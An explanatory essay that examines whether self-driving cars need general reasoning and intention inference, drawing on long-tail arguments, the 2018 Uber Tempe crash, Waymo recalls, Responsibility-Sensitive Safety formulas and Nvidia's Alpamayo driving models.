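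The self-driving car needs about 64 metres to stop when it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. If the mattress comes off and stops dead in the lane, braking alone won't prevent a collision, however fast the car reacts. But if the car slows by 3 metres per second when the corner of the mattress first lifts, the gap grows to 100 metres in 20 seconds. The car then needs only about 52 metres to stop, which leaves it more than a second and a half to react.

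A driver who sees a mattress loosely strapped to the roof of the car ahead would probably drop back or change lanes, even if she had never seen one come loose. She knows that wind gets under flat, light things, that a loose strap seldom gets tighter on its own, and that the driver of that car can't see the roof. She didn't learn this in driving lessons. A prediction model trained only on vehicle paths may detect nothing except a car holding a steady speed in its lane.

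### The argument in steps

1. Training data cannot cover every situation a car will meet in enough detail to settle what the car should do.
2. Some of the uncovered situations are dangerous for a car that handles them wrongly.
3. People mostly cope with such situations by using knowledge they gained outside driving.
4. Nothing else, such as stopping, calling for help or avoiding difficult roads, would make a car safe enough in them.

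Therefore, a safe self-driving car needs something that does the same work as that knowledge.

People who make the argument tend to leave out the fourth premise. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) moves directly from the rarity of long-tail events to the conclusion that the key "lies not in accumulating more data" but in robust reasoning. Writing for the robotaxi company Motional, Kannan (2026) argues in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that nobody can devise protocols for every edge case, so a car must think through new situations as a human driver would. But the argument needs a reason why cars are different from lifts, which also encounter situations their designers never foresaw and stay safe without any common sense because they can stop and have an alarm button.

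### Three meanings of "general reasoning"

The phrase "general reasoning" covers at least three abilities. One is transfer, or applying broad knowledge to a new case, such as knowing what wind does to a mattress. Another is explicit inference, or working through steps, such as concluding that if the strap gives way, the mattress will land in this lane, so the car needs more room. The third is understanding other minds, such as realising that the driver ahead hasn't noticed the strap. *nuReasoning* (2026), the paper on Motional's dataset, lists common-sense knowledge, spatial relations and interactions between road users as separate needs, but uses "reasoning" for all of them.

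The premises support transfer most directly, because the third premise is about transfer and doesn't claim that people work through steps. A driver who drops back from the mattress may be able to explain why only afterwards. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) note that people can understand a new scene in a fraction of a second. They suggest that a neural network could learn to produce the result of an inference without working through the intermediate steps each time.

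A car more plausibly needs explicit inference when its usual rules conflict and it has time to compute a response. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes driving out of his garage onto a one-way street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and finding that roadworks had closed the only legal way out. He worked out which rule to break and drove the wrong way down a one-way street.

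Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes a similar division. Waymo finds that vision-language models reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control, so it uses them to give "hints" to faster software. At 30 metres a second, a car would travel 60 metres while waiting two seconds for a model's answer. That delay is acceptable while the mattress is still flapping, but the answer would come too late to help once the mattress is in the air.

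The premises support the third ability more strongly if more of the uncovered situations depend on what somebody intends. Ed Olson of May Mobility told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision algorithms do a "pretty good job" with odd objects such as his disco ball, but that human behaviour is trickier.

If the goal is transfer, the survey is wrong to set reasoning against data. Vision-language models also get their broad knowledge from data, though most of it has nothing to do with driving. Zheng and colleagues' driving model also became much better at scenarios missing from its training as its training set grew. Even Motional's remedy is a dataset, which according to Kannan contains 105 hours of unusual driving selected from 10,000 hours. Its 247,000 annotations explain what matters in a scene, what the car should do and the risks of the alternatives. A model trained on it could learn to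 reason about new scenes, or just become better at scenes like those in the dataset.

### The common-sense tradition

In 2015, before robotaxi services began, Davis and Marcus argued in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* that a robot in an uncontrolled environment needs common sense to react properly to events nobody anticipated. For example, a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in a glass should not pour wine into it, but few texts mention this and the robot will rarely need to know it. Davis and Marcus conjectured that common sense has its own long tail of facts that people seldom write down or use.

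This conjecture poses a problem for the argument, because if a car needs a separate fact for every strange situation, common sense is as hard to cover as driving. Davis and Marcus reply in a footnote that an intelligent robot would infer the fact about the cockroach from more general knowledge. So reasoning solves the coverage problem only if a manageable amount of general knowledge gives the right answer in a far larger number of particular cases.

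They also point out that nobody had worked out how general such knowledge should be. For example, the rule that a pin leaves a hole in whatever it pierces is true of a carrot but not of water. The rule that things on roofs can fall off is a good reason to drop back from a flapping mattress, but a self-driving car that applied it to every roof box would often drop back unnecessarily.

Lake and colleagues thought machines would need causal models of the world, including the basic understanding of physics and of other people that infants already have. They compared the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, with AlphaGo, which beat him after learning from about 100 million games. They expected AlphaGo to need reprogramming and retraining to handle a board of a different shape or a rule that reverses who wins, changes that a skilled human player can adapt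 to.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" says that "perfect autonomous driving requires intuitive psychology", and that reasoning about minds, causes and physics would help most where there is little relevant data, as in unusual construction zones and natural disasters. Waymo's 2026 recalls over construction zones and floods fit those examples fairly well. But freeway construction is common enough for companies to collect training data on it, so the failures there are weaker evidence for general reasoning than they seem.

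Brooks used the narrow streets near his home to show how the same physical scene can call for different actions. When a vehicle blocks the street, a soft toot will usually move a driver who is texting. Tooting is cruel if someone is helping a frail person out of the car, and pointless if the vehicle is a delivery van. Behind a bin lorry, which will stop again every few yards, it is best to take the first side street. He suspected that people would end up wanting "our cars to be as intelligent as a human".

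Elon Musk reached a similar view after years of promising that Tesla would soon solve self-driving. In a 2021 post quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that generalised self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI". Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet* quotes him explaining that the road system is designed for "biological neural nets with optical imagers", meaning human brains and eyes.

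The boldest argument for general reasoning is that full self-driving is "AGI-complete", meaning as hard as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The online essay *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* applies this only to unsupervised driving on any road, and accepts that systems like Waymo's can work in constrained cities.

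Brooks does not hold this view, although his argument is easy to mistake for it. He wrote in a 2019 blog post that a self-driving car "does not need to have general human level intelligence". He argued that any machine with human-level intelligence could drive, so if driving was decades off, AGI must be at least as far away. When a reader agreed with him that the lack of AGI was preventing self-driving cars, Brooks replied that he had not said so.

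### Which predictions have driverless services overtaken?

In January 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this" and came eight years early, but objects that it still depends on remote human help.

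He also wrote in January 2026 that Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". By October, 319 Cybercabs were registered in Texas, although registration doesn't show how much they were driving.

Some of his other predictions have held up. He correctly predicted that Tesla would have no driverless taxis at the end of 2020, though Musk had talked of a million by then. He expects no driverless service to cover all the streets of his old neighbourhood before 2035, or to operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo was selling rides in 15 cities in October 2026.

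In 2015 Davis and Marcus thought it was not feasible even to attempt a program that could follow the intentions of characters in a film. Current language models can discuss a film's plot, and they can easily say whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the pin or the carrot. Commonsense reasoning now exists in some form, so the practical difficulty is making it fast and reliable enough for a car.

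Driverless services have shown that city driving doesn't have to wait for human-level AI, but not that cars can do without common sense. Waymo's cars still get common sense from remote staff and from a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini. Waymo describes the model as crucial for scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Even so, its November recalls covered how its cars handle manual traffic control as well as closed freeway lanes.

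### Could scale do the job?

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that improve with more data and computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. krim's *The Bitter Lesson about Self-Driving Cars* concludes that developers should not teach machines to drive the way humans think they drive. The industry has moved in this direction. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the self-driving company Wayve, told Understanding AI that the company's first pitch to investors in 2017 was "all about the classical robotics approach". Wayve later raised $1 billion to build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data.

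Sutton's bitter lesson is a good objection to handwritten reasoning, but not to models that transfer what they learn to new situations. Waymo favours a few large models because they learn what is relevant from data "rather than brittle human priors", and it expects them to develop complex reasoning. The lesson doesn't rule out explicit inference either. AlphaGo, which krim credits to Sutton's philosophy, combined its trained networks with a search through possible moves and replies.

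A harder problem is that scaling up data and computing power may not solve the rare cases soon enough. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) confirms that scaling improves forecasting and planning, but average performance can improve while rare failures remain. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept the bitter lesson, that general methods using more computation eventually beat hand-designed ones, but still think scaling alone is too slow.

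They assume a scaling exponent below 0.1, which is probably too pessimistic. But even with an exponent of 0.4, about the best that Naumann and colleagues measured on driving, cutting a model's loss from one in 100 to one in a million would take 10 billion times as much data, assuming the loss has no floor. Safety may not require such a large cut in average loss, but if it does, scale alone can't achieve it.

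### People fail in surprises too

Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, wrote in a comment on Brooks's 2017 essay that "humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them." A driver who takes a second and a half to react to the falling mattress travels 45 metres in that time, which is more than the gap. She may also panic and swerve into the next lane without looking.

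It is hard to check how often people cope with surprises, because police record crashes but nobody records the surprises that drivers handled. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver meets a real surprise every 10,000 miles and crashes once in 500,000. Even if every crash came from a surprise, she would have coped with 49 out of 50, or 98%. But some of those successes would be luck, and others would require only braking.

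Olson's example of a sixteen-year-old with a new licence has a similar weakness. New drivers can reason about situations they have never met, but they crash much more often than experienced drivers, so general knowledge evidently doesn't replace practice.

Templeton's objection does lower the standard that a car has to meet. A car that never looks away and brakes within a fraction of a second could handle surprises better than people overall and still drive over a lit firework that almost anyone would avoid. Whether its attention and fast braking make up for such mistakes depends on how many people they save from injury and how many the mistakes hurt.

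### Slowing down and staying away

When in doubt, a driver can slow down, a default that many dangerous jobs lack. This would work well for the mattress and require no knowledge of wind. A developer could train the car to drop back whenever something ahead starts moving unexpectedly.

The default works less well when stopping is itself dangerous, as it can be in fast traffic or in front of a fire engine. The car also has to stay cautious for as long as the hazard lasts. Brooks describes a Waymo that tried to squeeze past a delivery truck on his steep street in San Francisco while the driver was loading a pallet that stuck out beyond the truck's side. Brooks walked towards the car until it backed off, but because it didn't understand the hazard, it tried again within a minute. He had to make it back off three times in all before it stayed put. It eventually turned round, probably with remote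 help.

Developers can also keep cars away from difficult situations. Templeton argued that a robotaxi company can avoid roads that are often blocked and have remote staff handle any remaining problems. Brooks replied that cars couldn't avoid such roads in his neighbourhood, so by Templeton's reasoning it would get no self-driving cars.

Limiting a car's speed and where it drives can greatly reduce its need for general reasoning. At 25 miles an hour, the car behind the mattress needs only about 9 metres to brake to a stop, so it can wait for the mattress to fall. But a car in a limited area still meets people who do unexpected things, such as the man who lit a firework in front of a Waymo on an ordinary city street. The fourth premise is therefore stronger for a car that must go anywhere at any speed than for a slow shuttle on a fixed route.

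### Confidently wrong

A system that reasons can reach a wrong conclusion through plausible reasoning. It might identify the flapping corner as a flag and use that to justify keeping its distance at 40 metres. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo warned that the best models still hallucinate, and told Axios that a car has no equivalent of clicking "refresh" after a bad answer.

Waymo's answer is a separate safety system that checks every proposed path and blocks any that would exceed physical limits, break traffic law or risk a collision. This should catch a plan to drive into a wall. It is less likely to catch the mistake about the mattress, because following a car at a steady speed breaks no rule until the mattress comes off.

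Another precaution would be to let the reasoning model make the car more careful but never less careful. A hallucination would then usually delay the car instead of causing a crash. But the model couldn't help when the car should go, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

### What evidence would test the premises?

The Good–Turing estimate could test the first premise. If Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are right that the tail is enumerable, the share of new kinds of event in a large fleet's log should fall close to zero, which would cast doubt on the premise.

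No company seems to have published a comparison that tests whether unfamiliar situations are more dangerous for self-driving cars than familiar ones. This would require sorting crashes and near misses by whether the training data had contained the situation, then dividing each count by the number of times the cars met situations of that kind. If unfamiliar situations turned out to be no more dangerous than familiar ones at the same speed, rare scenarios would matter much less than people think.

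To test the third premise, researchers could have new and experienced drivers encounter loose mattresses and lit fireworks in a driving simulator. If both groups did well, the knowledge probably came from outside driving. If only the experienced drivers did well, it probably came from practice. If most people in both groups crashed, the premise would be false.

The fourth would fail if a driverless service with no broadly trained model matched careful human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles, counting the harm its cars caused by stopping in the wrong place. Waymo's record can't show this, because its cars have a vision-language model. But the company could test its system on rare scenes kept out of training, without remote help, first with that model on and then with it off. A third run could keep the model's broad knowledge but prevent it from reasoning step by step. If the car drove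 as well in the third run as in the first, most of the model's benefit would come from transfer, and explicit inference would add little.

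## Does safe driving require understanding what other people intend?

The case for general reasoning is stronger if safe driving requires working out what other people are trying to do. Suppose a man is standing still at the kerb of a street with no crossing, 40 metres ahead of a self-driving car. The car's software has to predict where he will be over the next few seconds.

One way to predict whether a man standing at a kerb will cross is to extrapolate from past movement. The simplest method assumes he will keep his current speed, so it predicts that he will never cross. A network trained on recorded paths does better. Some people in its training data stood at similar kerbs and then crossed, so it assigns some probability to his crossing.

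The other way is intention inference, which uses a road user's actions and the setting to estimate what they are trying to do. The software estimates how likely the man is to have each of several goals, such as crossing or waiting for a lift, and predicts what someone with each goal would do next.

### Two cues at a kerb

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the probability of each goal:

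P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence)

P(goal) is the prior, or how likely the goal was before the evidence. P(evidence | goal) is how often people with that goal produce such evidence. The forecast of the man's path is then an average over his possible goals:

P(path | evidence) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal | evidence)

The man glances at the traffic and leans forward. Suppose 10% of people who stand at this spot cross within the next few seconds. Suppose also that 60% of those who cross glance and lean as he does, and 10% of those who wait do too. Out of 1,000 people, 100 cross, and 60 of them glance and lean. The other 900 wait, and 90 of them glance and lean. So 40% of the people who glance and lean (60 of 150) will cross.

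Then a friend calls to him from the far side. Suppose this happens to 50% of people who are about to cross and 10% of those who wait. Of the 150 people, that leaves 30 who cross and 9 who wait, so the probability that he will cross rises to 30/39, or about 77%. Only the ratio between the two percentages matters, so 5% and 1% would give the same answer.

This calculation assumes that the cues are independent among people with the same goal. But the man may have looked up and leaned forward because his friend called, and he might have done that whether or not he meant to cross. In that case, the glance and lean give no evidence beyond the call itself. Friends called to 50 of the 100 people who cross and 90 of the 900 who wait, so the chance that he will cross is 50 in 140, or about 36%. Learning about the friend could therefore lower the estimate slightly, from 40% to 36%, whereas multiplying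 the cues would have raised it to 77%.

A model can learn the first cue from ordinary recordings, because many people look and shift their weight before they step out, and cameras capture this. The second cue is much harder to learn from trajectories alone, because a trajectory dataset stores where each road user was at each moment, usually with a map. The friend appears in it as a stationary dot on the opposite pavement, just as a stranger would.

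Adding video and sound would capture the call, but how it affects the chance of someone crossing depends on what it means. "Come on!" makes crossing more likely, "Wait there!" makes it less likely, and a shout to somebody else should change nothing. Because each of these calls is rare, a model that learned only by counting what happened next would need a lot of driving data to tell them apart. A model that had already learned from other sources why people call to each other might not need any extra driving data.

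Bayes' rule describes the right answer, but software doesn't have to calculate it in any particular way. A network trained on enough video could come close without listing people's possible goals. Listing goals and learning from video differ most when a cue is missing from the training data.

If hitting the man is at least a thousand times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should prepare to stop whenever the chance that he will step out exceeds 0.1%. That chance was already 10% before he moved, so the car should have been preparing to stop even before the cues raised it to 77%. The cues help the car decide how much to slow down, but they may be more useful for identifying the people for whom it doesn't need to slow down at all. Without that ability, a cautious car would crawl along every busy shopping street.

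### When the car's move changes the other person's

A man at the kerb watches an approaching car to decide whether to cross. If it slows down, he will probably cross, and if it speeds up, he will probably wait. The car therefore can't finish predicting what he will do before it chooses its own plan.

*Unfreezing the Robot*, a 2010 paper by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, showed how a robot can fail to cross a crowd if it forecasts each person's path separately and then looks for a route that avoids everyone. As the crowd gets denser, the areas people might occupy block every route, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem.

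Trautman and Krause argued that more precise forecasts wouldn't solve the problem, because even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would have walked in its absence might find no gap wide enough in a dense crowd. People get through crowds because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore forecast the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together, with each adjusting to the others. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, their planner's routes were about as good as, or better than, those the pedestrians took.

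Testing on recordings was limited because recorded people can't react to a robot. In 2013, Trautman, Krause and two colleagues tried the method on a real robot in a busy university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of their method.

Cars face a similar problem when they merge into dense traffic, where a gap may open only after a car starts to move over. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues described a way to plan for this in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They scored the outcome separately for the car and the other driver, and learned the driver's scoring rule from examples of human driving. The planner then solves one problem inside another:

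u_H*(u_R) = the value of u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the value of u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

u_R is the car's planned sequence of actions, u_H is the other driver's, and R_R and R_H are their scores. The first line is the driver's predicted best response to any plan the car might choose. The second is the plan that gives the car the highest score, taking that response into account.

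The simulated car behaved in ways that nobody had programmed. It moved in front of a human driver to make him slow down, and at a four-way junction it reversed slightly to encourage the other driver to go first. In a small driving-simulator study, people's responses shifted in the directions the researchers had intended.

The method assumes that the other driver has noticed the car and will respond sensibly. A driver who is looking at her phone may not notice the car or brake for it, so pulling in front of her could cause a crash.

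Drivers also differ in how willing they are to help. In *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Wilko Schwarting and colleagues borrowed a measure of selfishness from social psychology and expressed it as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward)

The angle φ describes how a driver weighs her own reward against another person's. At 0° she is purely selfish, and at 45° she gives both rewards equal weight. Suppose that letting a car merge delays her by two seconds and saves the merging driver five. Yielding increases her utility if 5 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which is true when φ is above about 22°. The software estimates φ from how she has been driving and uses it to predict whether she will yield.

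Using recorded motorway traffic, Schwarting and colleagues found that estimating how selfish human drivers were reduced errors in predicting their paths by 25%. This is good evidence that knowing something about a driver's motives improves prediction. But the 25% is an average over ordinary merges, and a driver who has been generous for ten seconds can still cut off the next car.

### What language models add

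Text about everyday life contains a lot of information about why people call to each other across streets. Vision-language models could in principle apply that information to a scene without having trained on recordings of similar scenes.

In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025), Mohsen Azarmi and colleagues tested how well general-purpose models could predict whether pedestrians in three collections of driving video were going to cross. Adding the car's speed and how it was changing to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 19.8%, which makes sense if pedestrians base their decisions partly on what the car is doing. Automatically searching for better wording of the question gave a further 12.5%. This is slightly worrying, because a forecast about a pedestrian shouldn't depend much on the question's wording.

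Gestures were harder to interpret. Tonko Bossen, Andreas Møgelmose and Ross Greer (2025) tested vision-language models on people signalling to traffic with gestures like "stop" and "reverse". The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, which penalises both missed gestures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Using descriptions written by human experts gave 0.70. Models have improved a lot since then, so the models' low scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. But even the expert descriptions scored well below 1, which suggests that some gestures are ambiguous out of context.

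By 2026, developers were also training models to explain interactions, using datasets such as Motional's nuReasoning. A model's accuracy on nuReasoning's labels is only indirect evidence that it drives more safely.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly predicted where she was going.

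According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software classified each object, assigned it a goal based on its class, and used that goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane, while a pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software could still forecast that pedestrian's path from their speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

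The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without those positions, it often treated her as stationary. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

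The consequences are clear in the timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was about 74 metres from the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber had limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, but the car could still have stopped in roughly 40 metres. By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

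The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. When the second was up, the car still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to when hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. Instead, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, and it hit her at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the test operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, among other factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

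The software in the Tempe crash could have done much better with a simpler method, so the crash does not prove that cars need a deep understanding of people. The woman was walking across the road, and projecting her movement forward from a continuous record of her positions would probably have shown that she was heading into the car's lane. Assigning goals made the forecast worse because the list of goals was so poor.

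Uber's test fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times, so a shortage of driving on that road wasn't the problem either. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, but Uber's designers had not properly allowed for it.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software drove. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, a system that only had to recognise a pedestrian on a collision course might well have saved her.

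Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Because the later version also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show how much each change helped.

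### A police officer's hand

Waymo's November 2026 recall, which covered its whole driverless fleet, involved a similar loss of information about a person, though in a much more capable system. 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) reports that cars running software from before a 17 September update could stop correctly for an officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped, and might enter the junction without permission.

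The recall followed the collision in which something briefly blocked a Waymo's view of the officer it was obeying. According to Claims Journal, Waymo completed the update on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced this recall together with the one for closed freeway lanes. The September date is probably when the corrected software first became available.

The public accounts don't explain why the car in the collision moved. One plausible explanation is that the software treated the officer's instruction as lasting only while he was visible. A human driver knows that an officer who disappears behind a lorry still wants traffic to wait, because his reason for stopping it still applies.

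A car might not need to understand any of that. It could follow a rule to stay stopped after an officer's signal until an authorised person waves it on, and contact remote staff if nobody does. But Waymo has also had trouble with a simpler rule of this kind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing red lights or retracted its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

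Before a car could apply even a perfect rule about staying stopped, it would have to work out who was signalling and to whom. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. An officer might also be beckoning to the car in the next lane, or waving at a colleague.

Hogan's better example is a rolling roadblock, which California's police use to clear debris or slow traffic before an accident scene. A patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre when he first encountered one, but he guessed he should stay behind. The Waymo that tried to get past police on a California freeway faced the same situation, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

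There may have been enough room to pass the patrol car without hitting it, but passing was wrong because of why the officers were weaving.

### Rules that do not read minds

Mobileye has long argued that safety shouldn't depend on guessing what other drivers want. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for keeping safe distances under stated assumptions about how other road users behave. A car following these rules leaves enough room in case the driver ahead brakes, so it doesn't need to know whether she is about to.

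The rules formalise five pieces of common sense:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something other drivers give, even when it is yours.
- Take care where you can't see.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

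or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes no harder than B.

Suppose the car driving at 30 metres a second behind the loose mattress takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 7, while the car in front brakes at no more than 8. The rear car travels about 84 metres before it stops and the front car about 56, so the minimum safe distance is about 28 metres.

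If the gap falls below that minimum, the rear car must start braking within its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never run into the car ahead, provided that the front car doesn't exceed the braking limit or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for this front-to-back case with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. Statistics from miles driven can't provide such a guarantee, which holds whatever the driver ahead is braking for, including things nobody anticipated.

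The guarantee depends on its assumptions, including how hard the car in front can brake. On a dry road with good tyres, some cars can brake at nearly 10 metres per second squared, including the Volvo in Tempe. If the car in front brakes at 9.8, the minimum distance rises from 28 metres to 38, so a car that kept to 28 could hit it.

The mattress breaks the assumptions because it stops dead when it lands instead of braking like a car. At 40 metres, the car behind has more room than RSS requires, but it would need the full 84 metres to be safe. It could keep that distance from every vehicle in case something fell off, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, because traffic couldn't flow normally. With cars 84 metres apart, a motorway lane would carry about 1,200 cars an hour at that speed, whereas a busy lane can carry more than 2,000.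 A driver who notices the loose strap can keep the extra distance from that vehicle and follow others more closely.

Pedestrians pose the same problem at lower speeds. Suppose a woman stands two metres from the car's path and could step out at any moment at two metres a second. She would reach the path after one second. The car is safe if, wherever it is when she moves, it can either get past within that second or stop before it reaches her. If t is the time she needs, this requires

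v ≤ 2b(t − ρ)

With the same braking and response time as before, the limit is 7 metres a second, or about 16 miles an hour. If she stands four metres away, the limit is 47 miles an hour. A strict bound therefore would not slow the car on a wide road, but on a narrow street with people along the kerb it would keep the car at 16 miles an hour for most of the way.

A designer could relax the bound by assuming that people who are facing away or talking to a friend won't suddenly step out. That assumption is reasonable, but it is about what those people intend. RSS also makes some assumptions of this kind, but it fixes them in advance and applies the same ones to everyone, whereas intention inference adjusts them to each person.

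*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) depends on a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and that where the line falls depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set RSS's parameter values. They also warn that a car that never affects anyone else would block traffic and confuse other drivers, so they reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody had to adjust. RSS therefore still relies on other drivers to make room, although it doesn't try to predict which of them will.

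RSS aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash, but a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop someone else from hitting it. When another driver breaks the rules, RSS requires the car to take evasive action if it safely can. The plan for this action assumes that the other car will continue its current motion. This is the crudest form of pattern extension, but it is probably good enough for a swerve lasting a second or two.

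### Which situations need intentions?

A car can drive safely without knowing what another person intends if it can allow for the worst thing that person might reasonably do and still make progress. It can usually do this when following another car. The car in Tempe could have done it too, because it had plenty of time to slow down for something crossing its path, whatever it was and wherever it was going. In these cases, the car should keep the room it needs to stop, regardless of what it infers about anyone's intentions.

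On a crowded narrow street, a car can keep people safe by planning around a bound on how they might move, but it will have to drive very slowly. Inferring people's intentions mainly lets the car go faster, with some risk, because it will sometimes be wrong about who is going to stay on the pavement. How much risk is acceptable depends on how badly a mistake would hurt someone, so the case for relying on intentions is much stronger at 20 miles an hour than at 40.

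Merging into dense traffic requires some model of how people respond, because a gap that needs nobody's cooperation may not appear for a long time. The car can easily test its prediction by signalling, moving slightly towards the next lane and seeing whether the driver behind makes room, while keeping enough space to pull back if she doesn't. It needs to predict how she will react, which is much easier than knowing why.

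Distances are least useful when a person's intentions determine what the car is allowed to do. An officer's raised hand, a rolling roadblock and a road worker holding a stop sign all change the rules for the cars around them, and a car can't follow the new rules just by keeping a safe distance. Developers can write rules for the signals they know about, but when the car meets one they haven't thought of, it has to infer what the person wants, or recognise that it can't tell and wait for someone who can.

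## How do driving models that reason work?

Knowing what a police officer wants helps a car only if it uses that knowledge to steer and brake. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which output a driving path as well as language, are the main attempt to connect such knowledge to driving. Nvidia has published unusually detailed accounts of how it builds them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first model in Nvidia's Alpamayo family, now called Alpamayo 1, and an overview for developers (Nvidia, 2026) covers later ones. Each model combines a vision-language model (the backbone) with a smaller network that plans the path.

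### From camera frame to path

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a delivery van that has stopped at the kerb and blocks the right side of the lane.

An encoder first converts each camera image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. For an image 448 pixels wide and 280 high, it computes a list of numbers for each of 640 small patches, then halves the resolution in both directions, which leaves 160 tokens. The released Alpamayo 1 takes four frames from each of four cameras, so at that rate it starts with 2,560 image tokens. Nvidia also tested an encoder that used only 8 tokens per image and found no loss of accuracy in the planned path.

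The backbone receives these tokens along with the car's recent motion and any text, such as a navigation instruction. Alpamayo 1's backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a general vision-language model that Nvidia had trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. Only about 25,000 of those concerned driving, though Nvidia later added 100,000 driving examples. The backbone computes internal features for every token and then writes a reasoning trace, one token at a time. For example, it might write that the car should move left within its lane because a stopped van is blocking the right side.

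The smaller network, called the action expert, plans the path from the backbone's stored features for the images, the motion history and the trace. It outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. A simple model of vehicle motion then updates the speed v and heading θ:

v_new = v + aΔt

θ_new = θ + κvΔt + ½κa(Δt)²

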